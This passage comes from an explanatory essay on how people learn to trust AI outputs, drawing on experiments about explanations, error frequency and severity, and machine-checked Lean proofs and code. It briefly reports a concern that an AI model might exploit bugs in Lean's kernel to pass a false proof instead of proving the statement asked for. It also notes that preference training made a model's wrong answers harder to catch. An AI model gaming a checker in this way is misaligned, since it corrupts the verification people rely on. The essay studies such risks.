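| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without explanations | Logical reasoning, classifying images |
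| Yes | 5 | Yes | Trivia, questions about Wikipedia, mazes |

In most of the 21 failures, the explanation listed the factors that most influenced the AI's prediction, such as a defendant's age. Knowing that age raised the predicted risk doesn't tell a judge whether this defendant will reoffend. In the three unclear cases, people also beat both the AI and people working alone when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

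Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed a check, so the neat pattern may partly reflect their choices. The questions also differ along with the explanations. Someone can look up the answer to a trivia question, but no explanation could settle whether a defendant will reoffend. The list therefore can't separate the benefit of a checkable explanation from that of a checkable question. The comparison between highlighted and written routes separates the two better, because the mazes were the same and only the format changed.

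Fok and Weld liken mazes to NP-complete problems, which are hard to solve but easy to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can mean searching through an enormous number of combinations, but checking one only means looking at each link once. Mazes aren't hard for a computer, but they resemble these problems in that a person does much less work tracing a given route than searching for one.

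A valid route through a maze proves that an exit is reachable, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable. A person who catches the error still has to find the right exit.

A small change to the question can remove the benefit. If someone asks which of three exits is nearest and the AI highlights a route to one of them, the route shows that this exit is reachable but not that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would do better if the AI drew the shortest route to each exit, though they would still have to trust that each route was the shortest. The shop owner's settlement advice has the same gap, since it can't rule out a better offer.

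The same explanation format can also help readers check one answer but not another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights his birthplace in a trusted encyclopedia, the highlighted text is enough to confirm the answer. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader may miss the later sentence in which the reviewer calls the film terrible.

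### Explanations that persuade

The researchers designed the maze studies so that the explanation for a wrong answer always contained a visible mistake, to keep poor explanations from confusing the results. A language model, however, can argue fluently for a wrong answer without making a visible mistake. Reading that argument may take less effort than properly checking the answer, while catching fewer errors.

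In the threatened-animals experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with AI explanations were faster but missed far more errors than people with retrieved paragraphs. The two groups rated the work about equally demanding, at 9.5 and 9.7 on a scale from 0 to 20. Irons and colleagues suggest that people with the paragraphs didn't have to search for evidence but still had to judge the answer themselves, while the explanations also recommended a verdict. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, people were similarly accurate whichever kind of help they had. For lists and summaries, people with AI explanations accepted more answers and judged them less accurately than people with the full article.

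The experiment may exaggerate the danger of AI explanations in general. The researchers instructed the model to justify whatever answer it received, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it seemed correct. People who believed this had some reason to defer to the explanations.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a milder effect among 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong.

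Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people accepted these answers less often than wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. In one, the model wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader can spot this contradiction without knowing anything about South America, much like the wall in the maze. But the contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Links to sources also reduced agreement with wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, uses this study to distinguish features that make an answer easier to check from features that make it look more authoritative or complete.

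Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to make checking impossible in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates AI answers, half of them wrong, to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most people with their training couldn't solve. Adding an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, and of wrong ones from about 53% to 58%. When people saw arguments both for and against the answer, they accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 53% and 47% is only a handful of answers. Even with arguments on both sides, people judged only 60% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

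Better presentation can help people catch a mistake when the explanation contains it. In an experiment much like the comparison of highlighted and written routes, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 students worked solutions to school maths problems, either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive formats. Students who read the text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and located the faulty step 66.1% of the time. With a diagram that linked each step to the next, both figures were about 85%. The students took about as long in either format, so the diagram seems to have improved detection more than it reduced the effort of checking.

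Nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error, so a student who rejected them all would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. Success at finding the faulty step is therefore the more convincing result. The researchers also told the students to look for errors, whereas the maze participants could choose whether to check.

A more accurate model's explanations don't necessarily make its errors easier to catch. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to decide whether answers were right after reading their justifications. The scoring gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well just by accepting everything from an accurate model. Judges tended to score lowest on the most accurate of the seven models, mainly because they missed more of those models' wrong answers. Training on people's preferences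 between answers may be one cause. In one test, judges read a small model's justifications for wrong maths answers they had accepted without them. They caught 72% of these errors before the model had preference training, but only 60% afterwards.

AI judges are an imperfect stand-in for people, although they agreed moderately well with 19 students in a small comparison. The students judged 84% of maths answers correctly without a justification and 81% with one. Rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't help the AI judges, but adding new information did, such as the results of a fact check or disagreements among the model's other attempts at the problem. This is compatible with the benefit of the diagrams, because a clearer layout helps readers find a mistake that is already on the page. Readers need outside evidence when the justification has no visible mistake.

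### Checking and trust

Most of these experiments measured whether people accepted wrong answers, not whether easy checks make trust grow faster. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting their results. They didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, and they gave feedback only during training, when people with 50×50 mazes saw the AI attempt about five and get one wrong. After that, participants could learn about the AI only by checking its answers themselves. People with a highlighted line probably noticed more errors than people without one, so they may have trusted the AI less by the end.

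Outside the maze experiments, existing trust can also affect whether people check. In *The Decision to Verify*, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once. But some who had high trust in chatbots accepted answers without using the tools, or asked the chatbot to confirm its own answer.

Irons and colleagues asked participants about trust at the end of their experiment. People who trusted the AI more had accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. Participants' trust in the material they checked against was similar whichever kind they had, and it had no clear relation to how many answers they accepted. Because the researchers asked only once, they couldn't tell whether trust led people to accept answers or accepting answers led them to trust the AI.

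## Experiments on how often and how badly an AI errs

In the maze experiments, participants had to find the AI's errors themselves, so the researchers couldn't control how many each person noticed. In other experiments, researchers tell participants after every answer whether the AI was right, which gives them a perfect, effortless check. The researchers can then control how many errors participants see, how serious the errors are and when they come. If people rely on the AI only as much as is justified, their reliance should depend on how frequent and serious its errors are, but usually not on their order.

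### How often the AI errs

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied how often an AI tool failed to draw diagrams from written instructions. Each of the 577 participants, all US adults, saw the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. For each diagram, participants saw the instructions and a sketch of the goal, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. At the end, they saw a summary of how often it had failed.

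Participants then bid the most they would pay to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. The computer drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price, not their bid, and used the tool, while everyone else paid nothing and went without it.

This method gives people a reason to bid what the tool is worth to them. If it is worth $0.30 to someone who bids only $0.20, they can't buy it when the price is $0.25. If they bid $0.40, they may have to pay $0.35, which is more than it is worth to them.

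A risk-neutral bidder, who cares only about average winnings, would bid $0.50 times the chance of success. The table compares actual bids with what such a person would bid if they expected the observed error rate to continue.

| Errors seen in ten tasks | Risk-neutral bid | Average bid | Chance of success the average bid implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 48% |
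| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 42% |

More errors led to lower bids, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, while the risk-neutral bid fell by 20 cents. People who had seen one error bid 18 cents less than the risk-neutral amount, and people who had seen five bid 4 cents less.

The standard is rough, partly because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and might have expected to fail through poor wording even with a good tool. But that explains the low bids better than it explains how little the bids varied. If everyone expected to write usable instructions 60% of the time, the risk-neutral bids would still fall by 12 cents, from $0.27 to $0.21 to $0.15.

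The limits on bids may account for some of the rest. Bids had to be at least zero and below the $0.50 reward, so a careless bidder whose best bid was $0.45 could underbid by far more than they could overbid. Careless bidding would therefore lower the average most in the group that saw one error.

Participants also had expectations before they saw the tool, and ten results are a small sample. If they had first considered every success rate equally likely (a uniform prior), the risk-neutral bids would be about $0.42, $0.33 and $0.25, a fall of 17 cents. By Trattner's formula for combining claims with experience, earlier expectations would need as much weight as about 23 observed results to shrink the fall to 6 cents. They would also have to put the tool's success rate just below 40% to match the actual bids. Probably few people were that pessimistic about AI and that sure of their view, so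 several of these explanations may apply at once.

Which diagrams the tool got wrong made little difference to participants' bids. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complex. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because they would make the tool seem unpredictable. The average bid was $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

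An exploratory analysis found an exception among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. After five failures on simple diagrams, they bid about 9 cents less than people who read or watch such material more often. Perhaps the others had already heard that AI can fail at easy things.

Someone who noticed that all five failures involved complex diagrams could have bid high for simple diagrams and low for complex ones, which would be the specificity Lee and See asked for. The main tests compare average bids, so they don't show whether people did this.

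### How bad an error is, and when it comes

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied how serious the errors were but kept their number constant. Their 364 participants reviewed 14 images that an AI had classified. Half of the experimental groups played military operators looking for threats, and half played social media moderators protecting teenagers. After each image, participants learned the correct classification.

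In 12 of the 16 groups, the AI made exactly one error, a false alarm about something harmless. The other four groups saw no errors. The error came first, last or at a random point, and was either mild or severe, according to ratings the researchers had collected from 117 other people. Everyone then rated their trust in the AI on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Type of error | Error came first | Error came last | Error came at random | No error |
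|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Mild | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

Freel and colleagues report average trust of 3.03 in the severe-error groups and 3.27 in the mild-error groups. These averages include people who saw no error. Without them, the averages are about 2.92 and 3.27, so the reported averages understate the effect of severity. People who saw a mild error trusted the AI about as much as people who saw none. After a severe error, one participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

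Trust was lowest when a severe error came last. Differences between individual groups were significant only in the military setting, where trust after a severe final error was 0.74 to 0.91 points lower than in several groups that saw a mild error or none. In the social media setting, trust was 0.55 points lower after a severe final error than with no error, but this difference was not significant.

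The researchers found no significant difference between the two settings in the effects of severity and timing, so the experiment does not establish that people forgive less when the stakes are high. With about 23 people in each group, it could also have missed a real drop among the moderators.

Whether it is rational to trust an AI less after a severe error depends on what "trust" means. If it means only expecting the answers to be right, severity should make little difference, because everyone who saw an error saw 13 right answers and one wrong one. Under a uniform prior, they should all expect an error rate of 12.5%. One error in 14 answers is weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 34%.

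Reliance should also depend on how much harm errors can do. A single severe error shows that such errors happen, though not how often. Someone who had assumed that the AI errs only on harmless borderline cases then has good reason to rely on it less. The questionnaire Freel and colleagues used also included questions about whether the AI was risky to use and whether using it could have negative consequences, so lower ratings may partly reflect a sensible judgement about potential harm.

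On the other hand, the severity of a single error can depend on luck. If the shop owner's formula leaves out 31 March, the owner loses little if that day was quiet and a lot if it was the busiest of the month. The formula has the same flaw either way, so an owner who forgives it after a quiet day is judging the formula by its outcome. Participants who saw a mild error in the military setting had a similar reason for concern, because a classifier that mislabels one harmless object might mislabel another object with worse results.

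The effect of timing is harder to justify. If errors occur independently and at a steady rate, their order carries no information. A recent error deserves extra weight if the system may have changed, for example after an update, but participants had no reason to suspect a change within 14 images.

The evidence for this recency effect is also weaker than the averages suggest. Freel and colleagues list significant differences between a severe final error and mild or no errors, but none between a severe final error and the same error at the start. The averages for the late and early severe errors differ by 0.26 points. The two groups that saw no errors differ by 0.14, which gives a rough idea of how much the averages vary by chance. Some earlier experiments with robots found that late failures did more damage, but another found that severe early ones did.

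If the effect is real, a company could make an unreliable system seem better by ending each session with its safest answers. Freel and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it.

### How slowly trust recovers

An early error leaves time for trust to recover, but a 2023 experiment found that recovery can be slow. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues had people play a betting game with a simulated AI. The researchers invented the game's 60 questions so that nobody could look up the answers. For each question, players saw the AI's answer and a confidence percentage, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. They then learned whether they had won.

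Normally the AI was right 70% of the time, and its right answers tended to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. One group of players saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal answers. They bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for players who saw only normal answers. They also judged fewer answers correctly, 78% compared with 89%. Five right answers with misleadingly low confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

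The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings after the wrong answers ended |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

Bets fell as the number of confidently wrong answers rose to five, but more than five didn't lower them further. More than 25 questions later, players who had seen five such answers were still betting 1.5 cents less than the comparison group.

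A low bet in this game means that the player wasn't sure how to judge the answer. A player who was sure that an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents on that, so bets don't quite measure trust in the AI. These players seem to have lost trust in the confidence percentages.

Their caution was more reasonable than it looks. Only about a quarter of the normal answers had confidence above 70%, and all of those were right. By question 40, a typical player in the group with five confidently wrong answers had seen about nine right answers and five wrong ones with confidence above 70%. That is an error rate of about 35%, and it was still about 26% at the end of the game. A player who gave every result equal weight would still have been wary of high confidence after all 60 questions. The caution cost them money because the AI had gone back to normal, which they had no way of knowing.

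The distrust also spread between subjects, which is harder to defend. In another version of the game, players answered both maths and trivia questions, and the AI gave confidently wrong answers in only one subject. Bets fell in both, and the drop in the unaffected subject was a little over half as large as in the other.

### Errors that people see and errors they don't

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people would give up a better forecaster after seeing its errors. In five studies with more than 2,300 participants, people forecast either how successful business students would be or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. Before choosing, each person saw the results of the model's forecasts, the human's, both, or neither.

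Human forecasts had more error than the model's in every study, by 15–29% in forecasts about students and 90–97% in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who hadn't. Of those who saw both the model's and the human's results, 83% saw the model do better. Even the people who saw it do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

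Some loss of confidence was justified. The model's forecasts for the students were off by about 23 percentile points on average, so people who hadn't seen its results may have expected too much of it. But the bonus depended on which forecaster was better, and the model was still better. A high error rate is a reason to stop using a system only if something else does the job better or the job isn't worth doing.

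Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people generally prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, though they describe the earlier evidence as mixed. For example, people relied on friends over algorithms to recommend books, films and jokes. Other studies, including the one by Dietvorst and colleagues, found that people turned to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err. People could still prefer algorithms in general and react this way if they start with high expectations of them and judge them harshly for falling short. Anthis and colleagues didn't offer a human alternative, so their experiment can't show whether people still judge today's AI tools more harshly than they judge each other.

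Algorithm aversion is a problem for the claim that easily checked answers earn trust faster. Checking exposes errors as well as successes, so it can lower trust even in a system worth using. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, confidence in the model was highest among people who had seen none of its results. Someone who takes a chatbot's settlement advice likewise never sees whether it was right. If a chatbot is right about 95% of formulas and 60% of settlements, the shop owner will see it fail only at formulas, and could end up trusting it more about settlements.

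### Beliefs that don't move

People may learn little from an AI's results even when they see every one. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked on ten questions in each of three tasks with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. After each question, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated the chance that its next answer would be right.

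The researchers compared each change in these estimates with the change that Bayes' rule would require, given how strongly the person held their initial view. They had measured that strength by asking people in advance how one right or one wrong answer would change their minds. On average, the estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. People who thought the AI was more accurate also used its answers more often.

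A track record is less useful to people who learn from it slowly. Someone who counted each result as half a result would need about twice as many error-free results before it made sense to stop checking.

In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same researchers, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, reanalysed the data and found that "half as far" described few of the individual changes. People left their estimate unchanged after 67.3% of the answers. When they did change it, the changes were on average about 95% as responsive as Bayes' rule would require. The average of one half therefore combines many cases of no change with fewer nearly full-sized ones. People were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they had expected.

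People who never changed an estimate in 30 questions ended a task with estimates that missed the AI's actual accuracy by an average of 29.5 percentage points, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else. Being right from the start therefore does not explain why they never changed their estimates.

Many participants kept a constant estimate in one task but not in the others, so it would be a mistake to divide people into those who learn and those who don't. An unchanged estimate may also come from rounding. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and holds that view as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier results. If the AI gets the fifth question right, the estimate should rise by less than 3 points under Bayes' rule, and a person who thinks in round numbers might leave the slider where it is.

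The 95% figure calls for similar caution because it leaves out every case in which people should have changed their estimate and didn't. It therefore can't show that people are good at learning once they pay attention.

Still, the distinction matters when helping people learn how reliable an AI is. If people respond too weakly to each result, more results will eventually make up for it, but if many results don't register at all, a running total might work better than another individual result. Biswas and colleagues suggest testing such summaries. A summary may not be enough, though, because participants in the diagram experiment got one of the AI's error rate and their bids still varied much less than the error rates did.

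### Frequency times cost

None of these experiments varied the frequency and cost of errors together. Anthis and colleagues changed how often the AI failed but kept the reward at $0.50, while Freel and colleagues changed the severity of a single error. To test whether trust follows the error rate times the cost of an error, researchers could compare an AI that makes a $10 error in 10% of its answers with one that makes a $100 error in 1%. Both lose an average of $1 per answer, so people should be equally willing to use them if trust follows that average and the right answers are worth about the same.

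More frequent errors and more severe errors each lower trust, as they should. The response to frequency is too weak in the diagram experiment, even allowing for its rough standard, and in the betting game it disappears after five errors. A severe error lowered trust by about a third of a point more than a mild one, but nobody assigned a loss to either error, so we can't tell whether that difference is too large or too small. Trust also seems to depend on whether people happened to see an error, and perhaps on how recently they saw it, though neither changes the average loss when the error rate is steady and already known.

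Experience is an especially poor guide to errors that are rare and very costly. Suppose an AI makes a $10,000 error once in every thousand answers, for an average loss of $10 per answer. After 50 answers each, about 95% of its users will have seen nothing go wrong. If they judge by experience, they will trust it as much as an AI that never makes such errors. The other 5% will have seen at least one, and may abandon the AI even if every alternative is worse. Neither group can learn the error rate from 50 answers. They would do better to estimate the cost of an error in advance and look for a check that catches it before they act.

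## Proofs and code: answers a machine can check

Mathematics comes closest to having a check that catches every error. A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The most widely adopted one, Lean, dates from 2013. Without a proof assistant, mathematicians have to trust authors and referees, because nobody can personally verify every result their work depends on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". In it, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says mathematicians can now work together even if they have never met.

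A Lean proof doesn't need a reliable author, because a small component called the kernel checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) point out that this makes Lean a natural fit for AI, because nobody has to take an AI's proofs on faith.

### What Lean checks and what people have to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as properly formed.

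This mistake would soon become apparent, because a false statement has no proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author fixes the problem with zero but mistypes the condition on *n*, so that *n* must be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets that condition, so the statement is trivially true and takes a line or two to prove. The kernel would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice that it wasn't Fermat's Last Theorem.

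A mathematician who knows Lean can usually read a statement quickly if Mathlib, Lean's main library, already defines its concepts. Experts have carefully checked Mathlib's definitions. When definitions are missing, the mathematician has far more to read. One proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some of these define the sporadic groups, which fit into none of the regular families. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

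In that case the proof is evidence that the statement is right. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. Xena's author considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly. But a proof wouldn't reveal a definition so loose that it let extra groups onto the list, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

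Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Xena's author couldn't compile it until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Readers also have to check that the proof has no gaps, which Lean marks with the word "sorry", and no added axioms that assume what it should establish. This is easy because Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem.

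### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena notes that the three withdrawn ones did not. This is weak statistical evidence for Lean because all three withdrawals came from one error, and an error occurring at random would have had a 55% chance of being in a manuscript without code. A stronger reason to expect Lean to help is that its kernel rejects a proof with a broken step, such as one caused by a sign error.

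That protection extends only to what the code covers. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

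Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but the manuscripts' true error rate could be higher. That figure includes only errors that someone found within a day, and nobody can referee 722 research papers that fast. Xena's author wrote in mid-November that even for many of the papers with code, nobody had yet systematically confirmed that the code proved what the paper said, but saw no reason to expect failures.

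### What was left to check in the Yang–Mills proof

Physicists use Yang–Mills theories to describe the forces between elementary particles. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the informal version runs to 1,147 pages. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists, who did not release it while they reviewed it.

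The committee relied on the computer to check the logic of the formal proof. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the Lean proof with the informal one.

They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was a little too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The kernel couldn't have caught this, because the theorem was true and its proof was valid. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues concluded that the hard question for a problem like this is whether the theorem proved is the one announced.

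The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Proof assistants don't check for that, because credit doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

Mathematicians had objected to the secrecy. The committee still thought a short, fixed delay was useful, but decided that physicists as a whole should set any such policy. It therefore released all the remaining material on 25 November, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it knew of. Anyone who uses that material before the assessments come out has to judge the statements without the committee's help.

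### When a check can replace a track record

If a check catches every error, the detection rate *d* is 1, and the average loss from wrong answers, *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, is zero whatever the error rate. People can then justifiably rely on the proofs that pass, even if the AI usually fails. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each attempt costs $1 to generate and check, a valid proof costs $100 on average and is as sound as one from a leading mathematician.

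A nearly complete check is quite different from a complete one. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 attempts and gets 100 right, and a check catches 99% of the wrong answers. The check passes the 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the answers that pass are wrong. If the AI were right half the time, only about 1% of the answers that pass would be wrong. Unless the check is complete, people still need to know the AI's error rate, and a small gap in the check matters most when the AI makes many attempts and usually fails.

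For this reason, even rare bugs in Lean's kernel are a concern. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that for many years people found very few bugs that could let a false proof through. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding them, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner, who develops Lean, has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone told it to. Still, most of the kernel's good record comes from checking proofs by people who weren't trying to fool it, so the record is weaker evidence of how reliable the kernel would be if an AI tried to.

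Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. A false proof would have to get past all of them. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, as long as standard set theory contains none. Anthropic's Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision.

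Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians checked it with con-leche. A bug in the software that runs con-leche could still cause a mistake, so Breitner also used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to exist.

A complete check can replace the author's track record, but readers still need reasons to trust the kernel and the definitions. Relying on these is a great improvement over relying on each author's record, because many authors share one kernel and one library. An expert who carefully reads a definition in Mathlib saves work for everyone who uses it later.

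A hastily built library would lose that advantage. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into formal languages, but they warn that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October 2026 to discuss AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that subject experts guide the building of formal libraries and that formal proof supplement existing practice rather than replace it.

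### Testing code and proving it correct

Code is harder to check fully than a formal proof, even though anyone can run it. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. This often takes a fraction of a second, but it covers only that input. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, so trying them all at a billion tests per second would take almost 600 years. If the function fails for one pair in a million, a thousand random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing the fault.

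Programmers catch more errors by testing awkward cases, such as an empty list or the last day of a month. But they can only test the cases they think of. If an AI writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

A proof can cover every input. In a March 2026 talk titled *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a data compression library, into Lean code. The new code passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

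Such proofs used to take too much work for almost all software. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. AI could do most of that work. People wouldn't need to read its proofs, because if the statement being proved is right, any valid proof is enough.

Getting the statement right is as hard for code as for mathematics. A natural statement to prove about a compression library is that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. But a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, while the shop owner would struggle to write down everything that accounting software ought to do. People will therefore probably keep using tests to check at least part of what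 they want from most programs.

### Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers

Even a fairly easy check fails if answers arrive faster than people can check them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a week the moderators of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned posting ChatGPT's answers there. They explained that the answers were often wrong but typically looked as if they might be good, and were very easy to produce. To spot a bad one, someone who knew the subject often had to read it in detail. People had posted thousands, more than the volunteers who maintain the site's quality could handle.

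If a user can generate and post an answer in 30 seconds and a volunteer needs 10 minutes to judge it, one hour of posting creates 20 hours of checking. Before chatbots, writing a plausible wrong answer usually took some effort, which limited how many people posted.

The two cases also differ in who bears the burden of checking and of errors. The shop owner both pays for a check and gains from a right answer, so the owner has good reason to check. Someone who posts an answer on Stack Overflow can earn reputation points for it, while volunteers check it and readers suffer from any errors. Posting unchecked answers can therefore benefit the poster even when it harms the site.

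A reader could often test suggested code in a few minutes, but the site is useful partly because readers don't have to. Other programmers have already tried many of its answers and voted on them. New AI answers had no such track record, and there were too many for people to test and vote on.

Mathematicians face a similar problem, since an AI can write papers far faster than anyone can referee them. Lean code reduces the work because a referee no longer has to follow every step. But someone still has to read the statements, and few people have the expertise to do that.

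### Why programmers used AI more and trusted it less

Stack Overflow's annual survey of programmers seems to be evidence against the idea that easy checks build trust. Code is one of the easiest kinds of AI output to check, and more programmers used AI each year, but their trust in the accuracy of AI output fell between 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Programmers using AI tools | Trust its accuracy (survey results) | Trust its accuracy (company blog) |
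|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | – | – |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 40% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 29% |

The usage figures come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and the lower trust figures come from its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The two trust series appear to describe the same survey responses. The higher one counts people who trusted AI's accuracy "highly" or "somewhat", while the lower one seems to count only "somewhat". About 3% chose "highly" in 2025, which is close to the gap between the series. Trust fell by 10 or 11 percentage points in both series.

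A change in the questionnaire may account for part of the fall. Stack Overflow notes, in its discussion of people learning to program, that the 2025 survey added a neutral option, which shifted some answers. But a neutral option should draw people away from both trust and distrust, yet the share of all respondents who distrusted AI's accuracy rose from 31% to 46%.

People can use AI without trusting it, which helps explain the rise in use but not the fall in trust. A programmer can rely on code that has passed good tests while expecting much of the AI's untested code to be wrong.

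Programmers may have expected too much of AI at first, then trusted it less as their checks showed its code failing. However, the timing fits this explanation poorly, because gradual learning should have lowered trust before 2025. Stack Overflow puts trust at 40% "in previous years", when many programmers were already using AI and seeing its errors.

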